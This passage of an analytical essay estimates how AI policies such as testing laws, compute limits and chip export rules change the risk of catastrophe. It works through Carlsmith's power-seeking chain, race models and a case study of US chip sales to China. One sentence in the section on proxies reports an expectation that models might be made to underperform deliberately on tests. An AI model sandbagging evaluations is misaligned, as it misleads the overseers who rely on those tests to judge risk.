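The product is about 5%. Carlsmith did not set out to assess policies, but he mentions regulation as a reason companies might hold back unsafe systems (the third step) or prevent very costly failures (the fourth). He also thinks new laws would be likely after a serious incident. The entries in the last column are illustrations.

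In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total estimate to more than 10% without giving new figures for the steps. Changing the third step from 40% to 80% would double the total, and so would raising each of the first five steps by about 15% of its value. Such a change would move a step from 65% to 75%, for example, and few people could say with confidence which figure is right. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the steps, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Sampling from distributions narrowed this range a bit, but he warns that it misses some of the correlations.

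To estimate a policy's effect, an analyst would change the probabilities of the steps it affects. If a testing law lowered the probability of the fourth step from 65% to 60% (an invented change), the total risk would fall from 5.1% to 4.7%, or by 0.4 percentage points. But Carlsmith's 65% already accounts for the regulation he expected, so the risk without any law should be higher.

A more serious difficulty is that the law may also change the later steps. Suppose it prevents only failures that people would have contained anyway. The fourth step might fall from 65% to 52%, but the fifth would rise from 40% to 50% because the remaining failures would be the worse ones. The product of the two steps would still be 26%, so the law would not have made an existential catastrophe any less likely.

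### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to many estimates of this kind. He argues in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* that people who avoid probabilities that sound overconfident can drive the apparent probability of anything down to zero. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, while ten steps at 97% give 74%. The objection applies to chains for laws as much as to chains for disasters. A lobbyist could make a bill look pointless by listing enough things that must go right and giving each one a modest probability.

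One problem is that the steps depend on one another. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's example of the election forecaster Nate Silver on Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination. Yudkowsky thinks Silver probably judged the later stages by what he believed at the start, without imagining what he would believe after watching Trump win the earlier ones. The same mistake is easy to make about the regulator in the testing law. The chance that it stops a launch may look like 0.5 today. But a regulator that has already gained access to the company and found a dangerous model has a strong case, so the chance might then be 0.8. That would raise the law's effectiveness from 0.3 to 0.48 and its effect from 0.9 points to 1.4.

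A chain also leaves out other ways of reaching the same outcome. Carlsmith accepts this and calls his estimate a lower bound, since power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all six steps being true. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. A critic in the discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* thought his 5% estimate far too confident, because it implies being about 95% sure that no such disaster will happen. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects to the framing of the steps, which describe how humanity might fail to avoid a catastrophe when they could have described how it might reach lasting safety. Giving each step towards safety a modest probability would make safety look unlikely.

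Carlsmith replies that arguing in very few steps, or guessing the answer directly, can hide how many things have to be true. Suppose an official says, without breaking the estimate into steps, that the testing law would cut the risk by 3 points. With the central values for the share, compliance and offset, the law could do that only if the tests removed all the risk from every company that obeyed, which the official has probably assumed without noticing.

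Carlsmith also restated his argument in three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, because he was trying to keep the versions consistent. Giving the long and short versions to different people would be a better check.

### Competing routes to harm

Suppose a catastrophe can happen by two independent routes, each with a 40% chance of causing it on its own. The total risk is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64%. Closing either route alone lowers the risk by 24 points, to 40%. Closing both lowers it by 64 points, which is more than the 48 points from adding the two separate effects.

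The share in the chain should therefore be the fraction of the risk that closing the route would remove, not the fraction of catastrophes that would start there. If the two routes are equally fast, each would come first in half of the catastrophes, or 32 of the 64 points. But closing one would prevent only 24 points, because in the other eight the second route would have caused a catastrophe anyway.

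Hazards are easier to combine than probabilities because they can be added. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the same conversion as the earlier example of a two-year pause, P = 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard over the period. A 40% risk corresponds to an H of 0.51, so two routes with that risk have a combined H of 1.02, which converts back to 64%. An analyst can add up the reductions in H from several policies and convert to a probability at the end. For small risks, adding the probabilities directly gives almost the same answer, since two routes at 1% each give 1.99%.

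How policies combine matters a great deal, even for small risks, when people can switch routes. If terrorists could build a weapon with help from either an American model or a freely downloadable Chinese one, restricting only the American model might achieve nothing, while restricting both might remove the whole risk. Two policies on the same route can instead achieve less together than the sum of their separate effects. If a 10% risk is proportional to the number of attacks that get through, and each policy would block half of them, either policy alone reduces the risk by 5 percentage points. Together they reduce it by 7.5, because the second blocks only half of the attacks that get past the first.

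Analysts will also miss some routes altogether. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that many possible AI catastrophes are ones nobody has yet imagined. They propose repeated rounds in which teams write detailed scenarios and insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism, for example by estimating their losses from a hypothetical radioactive car bomb in Atlanta.

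Missing routes distort the chain's result most when its numbers come from different sources. Suppose the 10% baseline is an estimate of the risk from all AI catastrophes, but the share of 0.5 comes from a list of routes that covers only 60% of that risk. If the law does nothing about the unlisted routes, the true share is 0.3 (60% of 0.5), and the effect is 0.54 percentage points instead of 0.9.

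### Proxies

Nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe directly, so analysts often measure a proxy, such as the compute a company uses or a model's score on a test. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends limits on training compute, arguing that compute is a practical proxy for risk because it is easy to quantify and companies need it to train the most advanced models. A proxy counts as evidence about risk only if the analyst states how changes in the proxy affect the risk and how uncertain that link is.

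Suppose a law cuts the number of very large training runs by 20%. If each 10% cut lowers the risk by between zero and 0.3 percentage points (an invented range), the law lowers it by between zero and 0.6 percentage points. Even if the 20% is exact, the effect on risk is still very uncertain. It could be zero if companies can train equally dangerous models in smaller runs.

Links also weaken over time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* warns that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability and would soon make any fixed threshold outdated. If the requirement halved every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need an eighth of that in three years, and a threshold of 10²⁶ would no longer cover it.

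Test scores have a different weakness, which is that they measure only a model's capabilities. Jackson and colleagues describe capabilities as sources of risk, not risks in themselves, because the harm also depends on who uses the model and how well the targets can defend themselves. Murray and colleagues address this by asking experts how a given score would change each quantity in their cyberattack model. This links scores to risk and gives a range for each estimate, but the range is only as reliable as the experts' judgement. A law can also make scores a worse guide to risk by giving companies a reason to change the score without reducing the danger. The AI Futures Project expects that some companies might make their models deliberately underperform in tests, though it thinks testers could probably detect this.

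A proxy for safety, such as slower AI development, can even improve while the risk gets worse. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, two domestic rules that slow the leading country reduce its own risk of causing a catastrophe, but they raise the risk to the world when a rival country is racing to catch up. The inputs to Gan's model are illustrative, so this result shows what could happen and isn't a forecast. The same concern applies to the ratio of American to Chinese compute, the usual proxy in arguments about chip exports, because a wider lead could make the world safer or more dangerous depending on what both countries do with it.

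## A worked case: American chip exports to China

In October 2025 the American government was considering whether to let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its B30A chip to China. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, estimated how the sales would change the ratio of American to Chinese compute. The institute, an American think tank, opposed the sales. Its report lists its inputs, so anyone can redo the calculation, and events in 2026 tested several of its assumptions.

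### The decision and the inputs

The B30A was to be a version of the B300, Nvidia's flagship Blackwell chip, with half the performance at about half the price. A buyer can connect twice as many of the weaker chips, so selling only chips with half the performance protects the American lead less than that figure suggests. The institute estimates that a Chinese company would pay only about 20% more than an American one for an equally powerful training cluster.

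The national action here is allowing B30A sales in 2026, and the baseline is a ban. The outcome measure is the new compute that the United States acquires in 2026 divided by the new compute that China acquires. The institute counts both in B300-equivalents, so a chip with a fifth of the B300's processing performance counts as 0.2. It uses three main inputs:

- American companies produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026, including the chips that factories abroad make for them.
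- Of the chips that do not go to China, 75% go to the United States and 25% to its partners.
- Chinese companies produce 167,000 B300-equivalents of their own.

Both production figures are forecasts. The institute estimated American output by assuming that the stock of Nvidia chips would grow 2.3-fold during 2026, which would require 4.34 million new B300-equivalents, and that Nvidia would account for 63% of American production. It estimated Chinese output by averaging two forecasts, 62,000 and 160,000, for Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, and then adding 50% for the other Chinese companies.

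### Two formulas, nine scenarios

Let P be American production, D Chinese production, and s the share of P that China buys or smuggles. The effect on American customers depends on whether supply is elastic, meaning that manufacturers can make more chips when demand rises. If they can, Americans still get every chip they would have got anyway, and the ratio is

0.75P / (D + sP)

If supply is inelastic, every chip that goes to China is one that somebody else does not get, and the ratio is

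0.75(1 − s)P / (D + sP)

Suppose American companies plan to make eight chips. With no sales to China, the United States gets six and its partners get two. If China buys four, the United States still gets six when supply is elastic, but only three when it is inelastic.

With a ban and no smuggling, s is zero and both formulas give 0.75 × 6.89 / 0.167, or 31. The same formulas give the results for the other scenarios.

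| Scenario | s | Elastic supply | Inelastic supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, no smuggling | 0% | 31x | 31x |
| Ban, some smuggling | 4% | 11.7x | 11.2x |
| Conservative exports | 16% | 4.0x | 3.3x |
| Middle exports | 28% | 2.4x | 1.7x |
| Aggressive exports | 45% | 1.6x | China leads by 1.1x |

In the conservative scenario, China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output, matching its share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 export controls. Since Nvidia makes 63% of the American total, that is 16% of P. In the middle scenario, Chinese companies stockpile chips, perhaps with government subsidies, and buy 45% of Nvidia's output. The institute calls this scenario "baseline", which is confusing here because it is a future with the action. In the aggressive scenario, China buys 45% of the whole industry's output, including chips from companies such as Google that normally rent theirs out.

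In the aggressive scenario with elastic supply, the report's text mistakenly puts China's purchases at 31% of planned production. That would give a ratio of 2.2x, while the printed 1.6x follows from 45%. The 31% is China's share of revenue once production has expanded to meet its orders (0.45 / 1.45).

Dividing the top and bottom of the first formula by P gives 0.75 / (D/P + s), where D/P is only 2.4%. Smuggling 4% of American production therefore adds more to Chinese compute than all of China's own output, and if 28% is smuggled, China's output hardly affects the result.

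### Which ban to compare with

The institute's summary compares a 31x lead under a ban with no smuggling to a lead of less than 4x with sales. A ban that nobody evades is an unlikely baseline, and the institute itself says it would take strong enforcement. With elastic supply, the middle export scenario cuts the lead about thirteenfold from 31x, but only about fivefold from the 11.7x under a ban with some smuggling. A government deciding only whether to sell the B30A should use the fivefold figure, because the difference between 31x and 11.7x comes from stopping smuggling, which is a separate action.

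The leaky ban scenario also has a weak point, which is its assumption about smuggling. The institute started from an estimate that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, calculated that this was 4% of American production, and assumed the same percentage for 2026. Because the institute expected American production to grow so fast, smugglers would have to move more than seven times as much compute in 2026 as in 2024. If they moved only the 2024 amount, the ban would give a ratio of about 25x, and sales would cut that ratio about tenfold.

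### A small and uncertain denominator

Under a perfect ban, doubling D halves the ratio, and nobody knows D well. The lower of the two Huawei forecasts gives a ratio of 56x, and the higher gives 22x. Estimates for past years are just as uncertain. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) reports that the Trump administration thought Huawei could make 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000.

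If D were 500,000, the ratio under the ban would be about 10x instead of 31x, while the ratio in the middle export scenario would only fall from 2.4x to 2.1x. So the headline figure of 31x is the least reliable number in the table, and the ratios for scenarios with large sales depend much less on how much Huawei can make.

The amount of compute that sales would add to China does not depend on D. In the middle scenario, China buys 1.95 million B300-equivalents, about 1.7 million more than the 0.28 million that smugglers would otherwise have brought in. Reporting the 1.7 million next to the ratio would have shown readers which part of the result holds whatever the value of D.

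Amounts are also safer than ratios when an analyst has to combine scenarios. Suppose, for illustration, that two scenarios are equally likely, one in which Beijing blocks nearly all imports, which leaves the ratio at 11.7x, and the middle scenario, at 2.4x. The two ratios average 7.1x, but the average amount of new Chinese compute is 1.28 million B300-equivalents, which corresponds to a ratio of 4.0x. Averaging the ratios therefore makes the sales look much less consequential than averaging the amounts does.

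Even the unit of measurement is open to dispute, because Blackwell chips, unlike the Chinese chips, can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which is faster but less precise than using 8 bits. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, the institute's second report (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025), puts the lead without exports or smuggling at 21x if one counts Blackwell performance at 8 bits and 49x at 4 bits. American companies were only starting to use the 4-bit mode, so the realistic figure lay in between.

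### New chips and old ones

The ratio covers one year's additions, but companies train and run AI on all the chips they have. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips that reached China before the United States tightened its rules in 2023, according to AI Frontiers. The same article puts the current ratio of total American to Chinese compute between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1.

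A rough calculation shows how much the choice matters. The institute's figures imply that the United States had about 4 million B300-equivalents at the end of 2025, and a ratio of 10 to 1 would give China 0.4 million. Adding the new chips of 2026 gives the United States 16 times China's total under a perfect ban, 11 times under a leaky one, and 3.6 times in the middle export scenario with elastic supply. Compared with a leaky ban, a year of sales would cut the ratio of total chips threefold and the ratio of new chips fivefold. If sales continued for several years, the ratio of total chips would move towards the ratio of new chips.

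The two measures are easy to confuse. *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes the institute's December estimates as a lead in installed compute, but Khan and colleagues calculated the lead in compute produced in 2026.

The difference could soon matter in law. AI Frontiers describes a proposal by John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China, to allow exports only while total American data-centre compute is at least ten times China's. Estimates of that ratio run from 9 to 12, so officials could not say confidently whether exports would be legal today. According to the article, an annual estimate could make this worse, because one mistake would wrongly allow or block a whole year of orders.

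### Would sales slow Chinese chipmaking?

The main argument for selling is that D in the formula would be lower in later years with sales than without them. As Phillips-Robins explains it, Trump's officials hope that Nvidia will take customers from Chinese chipmakers, who would then lose revenue and the feedback they need to improve their products.

The institute replies that Huawei cannot make nearly enough chips, because the United States and its allies restrict China's access to chipmaking machinery, so Nvidia would mostly fill orders that Huawei could not. It adds that Beijing will reserve customers for Huawei whatever Washington does, for example by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure. If the aim is to hold Huawei back, the institute would rather tighten the controls on machinery, especially on deep ultraviolet immersion lithography tools, which print the circuits of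 advanced chips.

The argument for selling cannot succeed on the institute's own measure. Even if sales eliminated all Chinese production in 2026, the ratio in the middle scenario would rise only from 2.4x to 2.6x, because Chinese production is so small. But the measure covers only one year, which partly explains this result. If Chinese production without sales doubled every year from 167,000 in 2026 (an assumption invented for illustration), China would make about 5 million B300-equivalents between 2027 and 2030. A year of sales adds 1.7 million, so it would leave China with no more compute overall only if it cut that later production by about a third.

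A third seems a lot to expect from one year of lost customers, especially if Huawei is selling everything it can make. Repeated sales might do more damage to Huawei, but they would also keep adding American chips. The timing also weakens the argument if the most dangerous period of AI development comes soon, because the extra chips arrive immediately and any reduction comes later. But many of the chips sold in 2026 would be obsolete by 2030, and Huawei might still be weaker then. The institute probably has the stronger argument as long as the controls on machinery hold, and it says in its report that its production forecasts depend on them.

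The institute cites Beijing's determination to protect Huawei as a reason why sales would not hurt the company. This is in tension with its export scenarios, in which Chinese companies buy roughly as many American chips as they like. Chinese regulators were already barring purchases of some weaker Nvidia chips in 2025, but the institute expected such restrictions to be short-lived or to shrink because China could not meet its own demand.

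### What happened to the H200

Trump decided in November 2025 not to sell China the B30A, so nobody can check the export scenarios against B30A shipments. The closest test is the H200, the best chip in Nvidia's older Hopper generation, with about a quarter of the B300's processing performance.

In December 2025, Khan and colleagues used nearly the same method to assess H200 sales to China. They assumed that Chinese companies would spend as much as in the B30A scenarios but get only 70% as much computing power for the money, and that smugglers would keep bringing in Blackwell chips. Unrestricted sales would then shrink the American lead to between 6.7x and 1.2x, according to their summary, though the body of the report gives 1.3x at the low end. They noted that Beijing had placed no restrictions on the H200 and expected Chinese companies to buy it in large quantities.

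On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Officials had previously refused such exports by default, but would now consider each application. According to JD Supra, the rule covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000. This limit lets in the H200 but would have excluded the B30A, at an estimated 30,000. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists several conditions, including that shipments to China could not exceed half of those to American customers and could not reduce the production capacity available to Americans. AI Frontiers calculated that the cap on shipments might still allow 2 million sales.

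Very few chips reached China. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 that summer. By November about 600,000 were sitting in Hong Kong, two people told Reuters (CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). Later that month Nvidia said that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October but was no longer shipping them, and it did not explain why (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

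These figures are hard to reconcile. The institute puts the 2025 price of an H200 at $40,000 to $55,000, so $2.4 billion buys between 44,000 and 60,000 chips. That matches the reports of several companies getting about 10,000 each, but it is less than a tenth of the Hong Kong stockpile. Perhaps most of the stored chips do not yet count as sales, or the anonymous sources were wrong about the number.

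In the institute's units, 50,000 H200s are about 13,000 B300-equivalents. Adding them to the leaky ban scenario lowers the ratio from 11.7x to 11.3x. Releasing all 600,000 from Hong Kong would lower it to 8.6x, which is a real drop but still far above 2.4x.

### Who held the chips back

Beijing seems to have been the main obstacle. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, reports that the White House adviser David Sacks said in January that China was "rejecting" the H200. Washington had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy the chip. But according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, Beijing approved imports case by case and made each company keep most of its American allowance of up to 100,000 chips outside the mainland. Washington was, if anything, in a hurry. The Information's *U.S. Commerce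 Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

If ten companies were each allowed 100,000 chips and only 50,000 arrived in total, the offset was about 95%. This estimate includes only chips that entered mainland China, and a Chinese company may be able to use the rest of its allowance in a data centre abroad.

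Phillips-Robins predicted "a trickle, not a flood" in December 2025. He expected Washington to approve sales slowly and use each shipment as leverage, and he mentioned friction from Beijing as a further cause of delay. The prediction was right, but mostly because of Beijing. This matters when using his forecast to judge the next decision, because Beijing could change its mind without any action by the United States.

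### Which assumptions held

China did face a shortage of chips. Huawei's Eric Xu claims that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China but admits that the company cannot make enough of them even for Chinese customers, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. CNA reports that the unofficial price of a server with eight H200s roughly tripled in a year. The institute was also right that Beijing would protect Huawei, but it expected the shortage to make Beijing relent, and that had not happened by November 2026.

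The institute's figure for Chinese production now looks low. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 25 times less compute than Nvidia, while the institute's inputs imply 39 times less. If the newer estimate applies to 2026 and Nvidia's output is what the institute assumed, D is about 260,000, and the perfect ban gives about 20x instead of 31x. Demand for Huawei's chips is growing. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of a newer model in Inner Mongolia, though this plan does not show that Huawei can make the chips on time.

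The evidence on supply favours the inelastic formula. On 16 November the American government moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies thought this could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion next year, but that Nvidia said its backlog of orders was large enough that its total revenue would not suffer. If that is true, the chips that Chinese companies cannot have will go to other customers who were already waiting for them.

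The Jefferies estimate also suggests that remote use may matter far more than the H200 sales did. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* quotes Tencent's president as saying that the new rule "sets everyone back in China". The institute's ratio misses remote use because it counts a chip in Malaysia as a partner's chip even when a Chinese company is using it. If Chinese companies rented a tenth of the partners' new chips (an invented share), they would gain 172,000 B300-equivalents, more than the institute's figure for all Chinese production. The ratio under the leaky ban would then fall from 11.7x to 8.4x.

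Too few chips got through to test whether sales would have slowed Huawei. ServerNews reports that earlier American restrictions on the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, prompted Beijing to push companies towards Chinese alternatives, which gives some support to the argument for selling. But Phillips-Robins points out that China's drive for self-sufficiency began long before the American controls.

### From a ratio to a risk

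The institute says that a large compute lead lets the United States train better models, support more frontier companies and run more AI for more users. These are gains in American competitiveness, not reductions in the probability of a catastrophe, which the report does not estimate. An analyst who wants to use its figures in the formula for national leverage has to supply two further links.

The ratio of American to Chinese compute is weak evidence of what each country's developers can do, partly because it doesn't show how the compute is divided among them. If four American developers share their country's compute equally and a single Chinese developer gets all of China's, a national lead of 10 to 1 gives each American company a lead of only 2.5 to 1. Better algorithms can also make up for missing chips, so having less compute may only delay a developer from reaching a dangerous level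 of ability.

The second link runs from those abilities to the risk. People who agree on the chip numbers can still disagree about whether sales are dangerous. In this invented example, two analysts both accept that B30A sales would cut the ratio of new compute from 11.7x to 2.4x. The table shows, in percentage points, how each thinks the sales would change the probability of a catastrophe by 2040.

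| Type of catastrophe | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| American developer loses control of AI | +0.3 | 0 |
| Chinese developer loses control of AI | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Misuse | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Conflict | 0 | −0.5 |
| Concentration of power | 0 | −0.2 |
| Total | +0.8 | −0.4 |

The first analyst thinks that American companies with a large lead would use some of it to work on safety, and that selling chips to China would take away that chance. The second doubts that the companies would slow down, and worries more that China's leaders would risk a war to prevent a permanent American lead. The second also thinks that a large lead makes it easier for one company or government to seize power. Better estimates of Huawei's output would not reduce their disagreement, because it is about how people would behave with a larger or smaller lead.

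A third analyst might care mainly about the world's total compute, believing that more compute anywhere brings dangerous systems sooner. Compared with a leaky ban, the middle export scenario adds about 1.7 million B300-equivalents to that total if supply is elastic and none if it is inelastic. This analyst would therefore worry less about sales when supply is inelastic, even though the American lead is then 1.7x instead of 2.4x.

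## How other countries and companies respond

Estimating a law's effect while holding everyone else fixed means assuming that foreign governments and companies would behave the same with or without the law. This assumption matters more than any other in these estimates. Poor compliance or weak tests can eliminate a law's effect, but the responses of others can make even a well-run law increase the risk, or make a modest law reduce it by more than the law's direct effect.

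Suppose two analysts agree that a law would directly lower the risk by 1 percentage point. The table shows how much of that reduction each expects the responses of other countries and companies to undo. The figures are invented, and a minus sign means a response lowers the risk further.

| Response | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Companies relocate | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A rival catches up | 0.6 | 0.1 |
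| Another government retaliates | 0.2 | 0 |
| A substitute industry grows abroad | 0.1 | 0 |
| Others imitate the law | 0 | −0.5 |
| A reassured rival slows down | 0 | −0.2 |
| Total | 1.2 | −0.5 |
| Effect of the law | −0.2 | 1.5 |

The law's direct effect is 1 point, so each total equals its offset. The pessimist's offset is above 1, so the law backfires. The optimist's offset is negative because other countries add to the law's effect.

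If the pessimist has a 30% chance of being right and the optimist 70%, the expected effect is 0.99 points. Someone who ignored all responses by other countries and companies would get almost the same figure by coincidence, but would miss the possibility that the law might do harm.

### Six responses

Relocation means moving the regulated work to a country without the rule. If the catastrophe would be worldwide, moving the work does nothing to reduce the risk, and the risk rises if the new host supervises the company less than the old one did. How easily a company can avoid a rule depends on what triggers it. Moving a training run to a data centre abroad is easier than giving up a large market, so a rule that covers everyone who sells in the country is harder to avoid than one that covers only training there. The company also needs a host country with enough chips. American companies may be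 unable to move, since Trump said in November that he would not let them build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

A rival catches up if the leading country slows down and the rival does not. The rival may then build a dangerous system first, or the leader may drop its precautions as the gap closes. How strongly the rival responds depends on what limits its progress. A country that is short of chips cannot speed up in response. A rival that progresses mainly by copying the leader will slow down too, so the offset will be negative, meaning that the rival's response adds to the effect of the leader's slowdown.

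Retaliation adds to the offset when it makes a government weaken or withdraw its action. In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to American chip controls (The Straits Times, *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*, 2026). China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, which chipmakers need, and its export controls helped make the United States back down in the 2025 trade war. If a chip rule had a 40% chance of provoking such a ban, and the government then had a 50% chance of withdrawing the rule (both figures are invented), retaliation would add 0.2 to the offset.

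A threat of retaliation is weaker evidence. On 17 November 2026 China's Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if Washington kept its new limits on remote access to chips, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later the ministry extended its suspension of the mineral ban until 27 January, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). China may be saving the ban for negotiations over the trade truce, which expires on 10 January.

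A substitute industry can grow when an export control removes foreign competition from the rival's home market. Trump uses this argument to support selling older chips, saying that China will otherwise make its own. The industry grows slowly, so the size of the offset depends on the date of the outcome. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, expects China to need until about 2035 to compete seriously on compute. The offset might therefore be small for a catastrophe before 2030 and large for one before 2045. If China would build the industry at the same speed without the control, as Alexander believes, the industry belongs in the baseline and adds nothing to the offset.

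A national law lowers the risk further if other governments copy it, or if companies apply its requirements worldwide because one set of procedures is cheaper than several. This effect is easy to overestimate. Alexander finds much the same requirements in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. New York may have learned from California, but legislators in both states may have listened to the same experts, in which case New York would have acted without California's example.

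A rival that is racing out of fear has less reason to hurry if it sees the leader slow down. Alexander suggests that visible American concern about safety could strengthen the Chinese officials who share it. But the rival has to believe the slowdown is real. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump told reporters in September that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because the United States was ahead. A government that interprets calls for restraint this way may treat a real slowdown as a trick, or as a chance to overtake.

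### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) provides the standard formal model of a race between AI developers. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so a team loses one unit of speed for each unit of safety it adds. The winner's s is the probability that its AI is safe. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

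In equilibrium no team can gain by changing only its own safety level. The result depends on what the teams know:

- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses s = μ/(ne).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(1 + (n − 1)e).
- If everyone knows everything, the winner chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team.

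A result above 1 counts as 1. The last formula has a simple explanation when e is 1. The second team can win only by being less safe than the leader by more than Δ, and it is willing to give up all its safety to do so. The leader can therefore be sure of staying ahead only if its own safety is no greater than its lead, Δ.

With μ = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
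|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| All capabilities | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

The danger in this race increases with the number of teams, the enmity between them, and how much they know about each other's progress. Such knowledge adds to the danger because a team that knows it is behind will gamble, and a leader that knows its rival is close will cut back on safety to stay ahead.

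The model can also show what happens when a law forces only the leader to be completely safe. In an example with two teams, an enmity of 1 and public capabilities, the risk without the law is 70% if the leader is ahead by 0.3. With the law, the rival can win at a safety level of just under 0.7, so the risk falls to about 30%. An analyst who assumed the leader would still win would expect no risk, so the offset is 30/70, or about 0.4. If the leader is ahead by 0.7, the risk without the law is 30%. With the law, the rival has to cut its safety to just under 0.3 to win, so the risk rises to about 70% and the offset is 70/30, or about 2.3. With an enmity of 0.5, a rival that far behind would rather let the leader win safely.

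Several of these results depend on the assumptions. If finishing second still has some value, losing matters less, which lowers the risk much as lower enmity does. When enmity is low, adding a team can also lower the risk slightly. With e = 0.1, μ = 1 and each team knowing only its own capability, a third team lowers the risk from 39.4% to 37.5%, because the best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two. If safety work also made a model more useful to customers, teams would have much less reason to skimp on it.

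The finding about information is the easiest to misuse because it applies to knowledge of capabilities, in a model where teams cannot make binding agreements. Information could make the race safer if teams could observe each other's safety levels and promise to match them, so the model is a poor argument against inspections.

### Emissions, and what changes for AI

Economists studied the same problem earlier, with pollution. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, considers a country that cuts its emissions by more than its own interest requires. Other countries then suffer less damage. If each further tonne does more harm than the last, they also have less reason to cut their own emissions, so they pollute more and undo part of the first country's cut.

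In a simple version with two countries, the second country adds b/(1 + b) tonnes of emissions for each tonne the first one cuts. Here b is the rate at which the damage from an extra tonne rises with total emissions, divided by the rate at which the cost of avoiding a tonne rises with each further cut. If b is 0.5 and the first country cuts 30 tonnes, the second adds 10, so the offset is a third. The offset approaches 1 as b grows but never reaches it. If every tonne does the same damage, b is zero and the second country adds nothing.

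When countries bargain over emissions, an early commitment by one can leave the total higher than it would otherwise have been, because it weakens that country's negotiating position. Suppose, with invented figures, that two countries emit 100 tonnes each and would agree to cut to 70 each, for a total of 140. Before the talks, one of them commits to cut to 90 whatever happens. The other now gets some cleaner air even if the talks fail, so it can hold out for better terms. It might agree to cut only to 80 while the first country cuts to 65, for a total of 145.

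This result is sensitive to the model's assumptions. If the countries can pay each other, they can agree on the level of total emissions that is best for them jointly, and the commitment changes only who pays. With two identical countries, constant damage per tonne and steadily rising costs, the commitment slightly lowers total emissions. It can raise them if the country that commits has higher costs than the other. Zagonari (1998), in *International pollution problems*, points out that Hoel's framework is static, so other countries have no time to learn from an example.

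Trade can also reverse how other countries respond. Copeland and Taylor (2005), in *Free trade and global warming*, split the response to emissions cuts into free riding, the movement of polluting production abroad, and the effect of changed incomes. In their model, emissions cuts by rich countries can lead poor countries to cut theirs out of self-interest.

With AI, one country's caution may also make others more careful, the opposite of Hoel's result. Suppose an American and a Chinese developer can each independently cause a catastrophe that destroys both countries, and the Chinese risk is 20%. If the American risk is 30%, eliminating the Chinese risk lowers the total risk by 14 percentage points. If the American risk is only 10%, it lowers the total by 18 points. American caution therefore gives China more reason to be careful, because China is more likely to survive to enjoy the benefit.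 The race has the opposite effect, and neither model shows which effect is stronger.

### When a rival would rather stop

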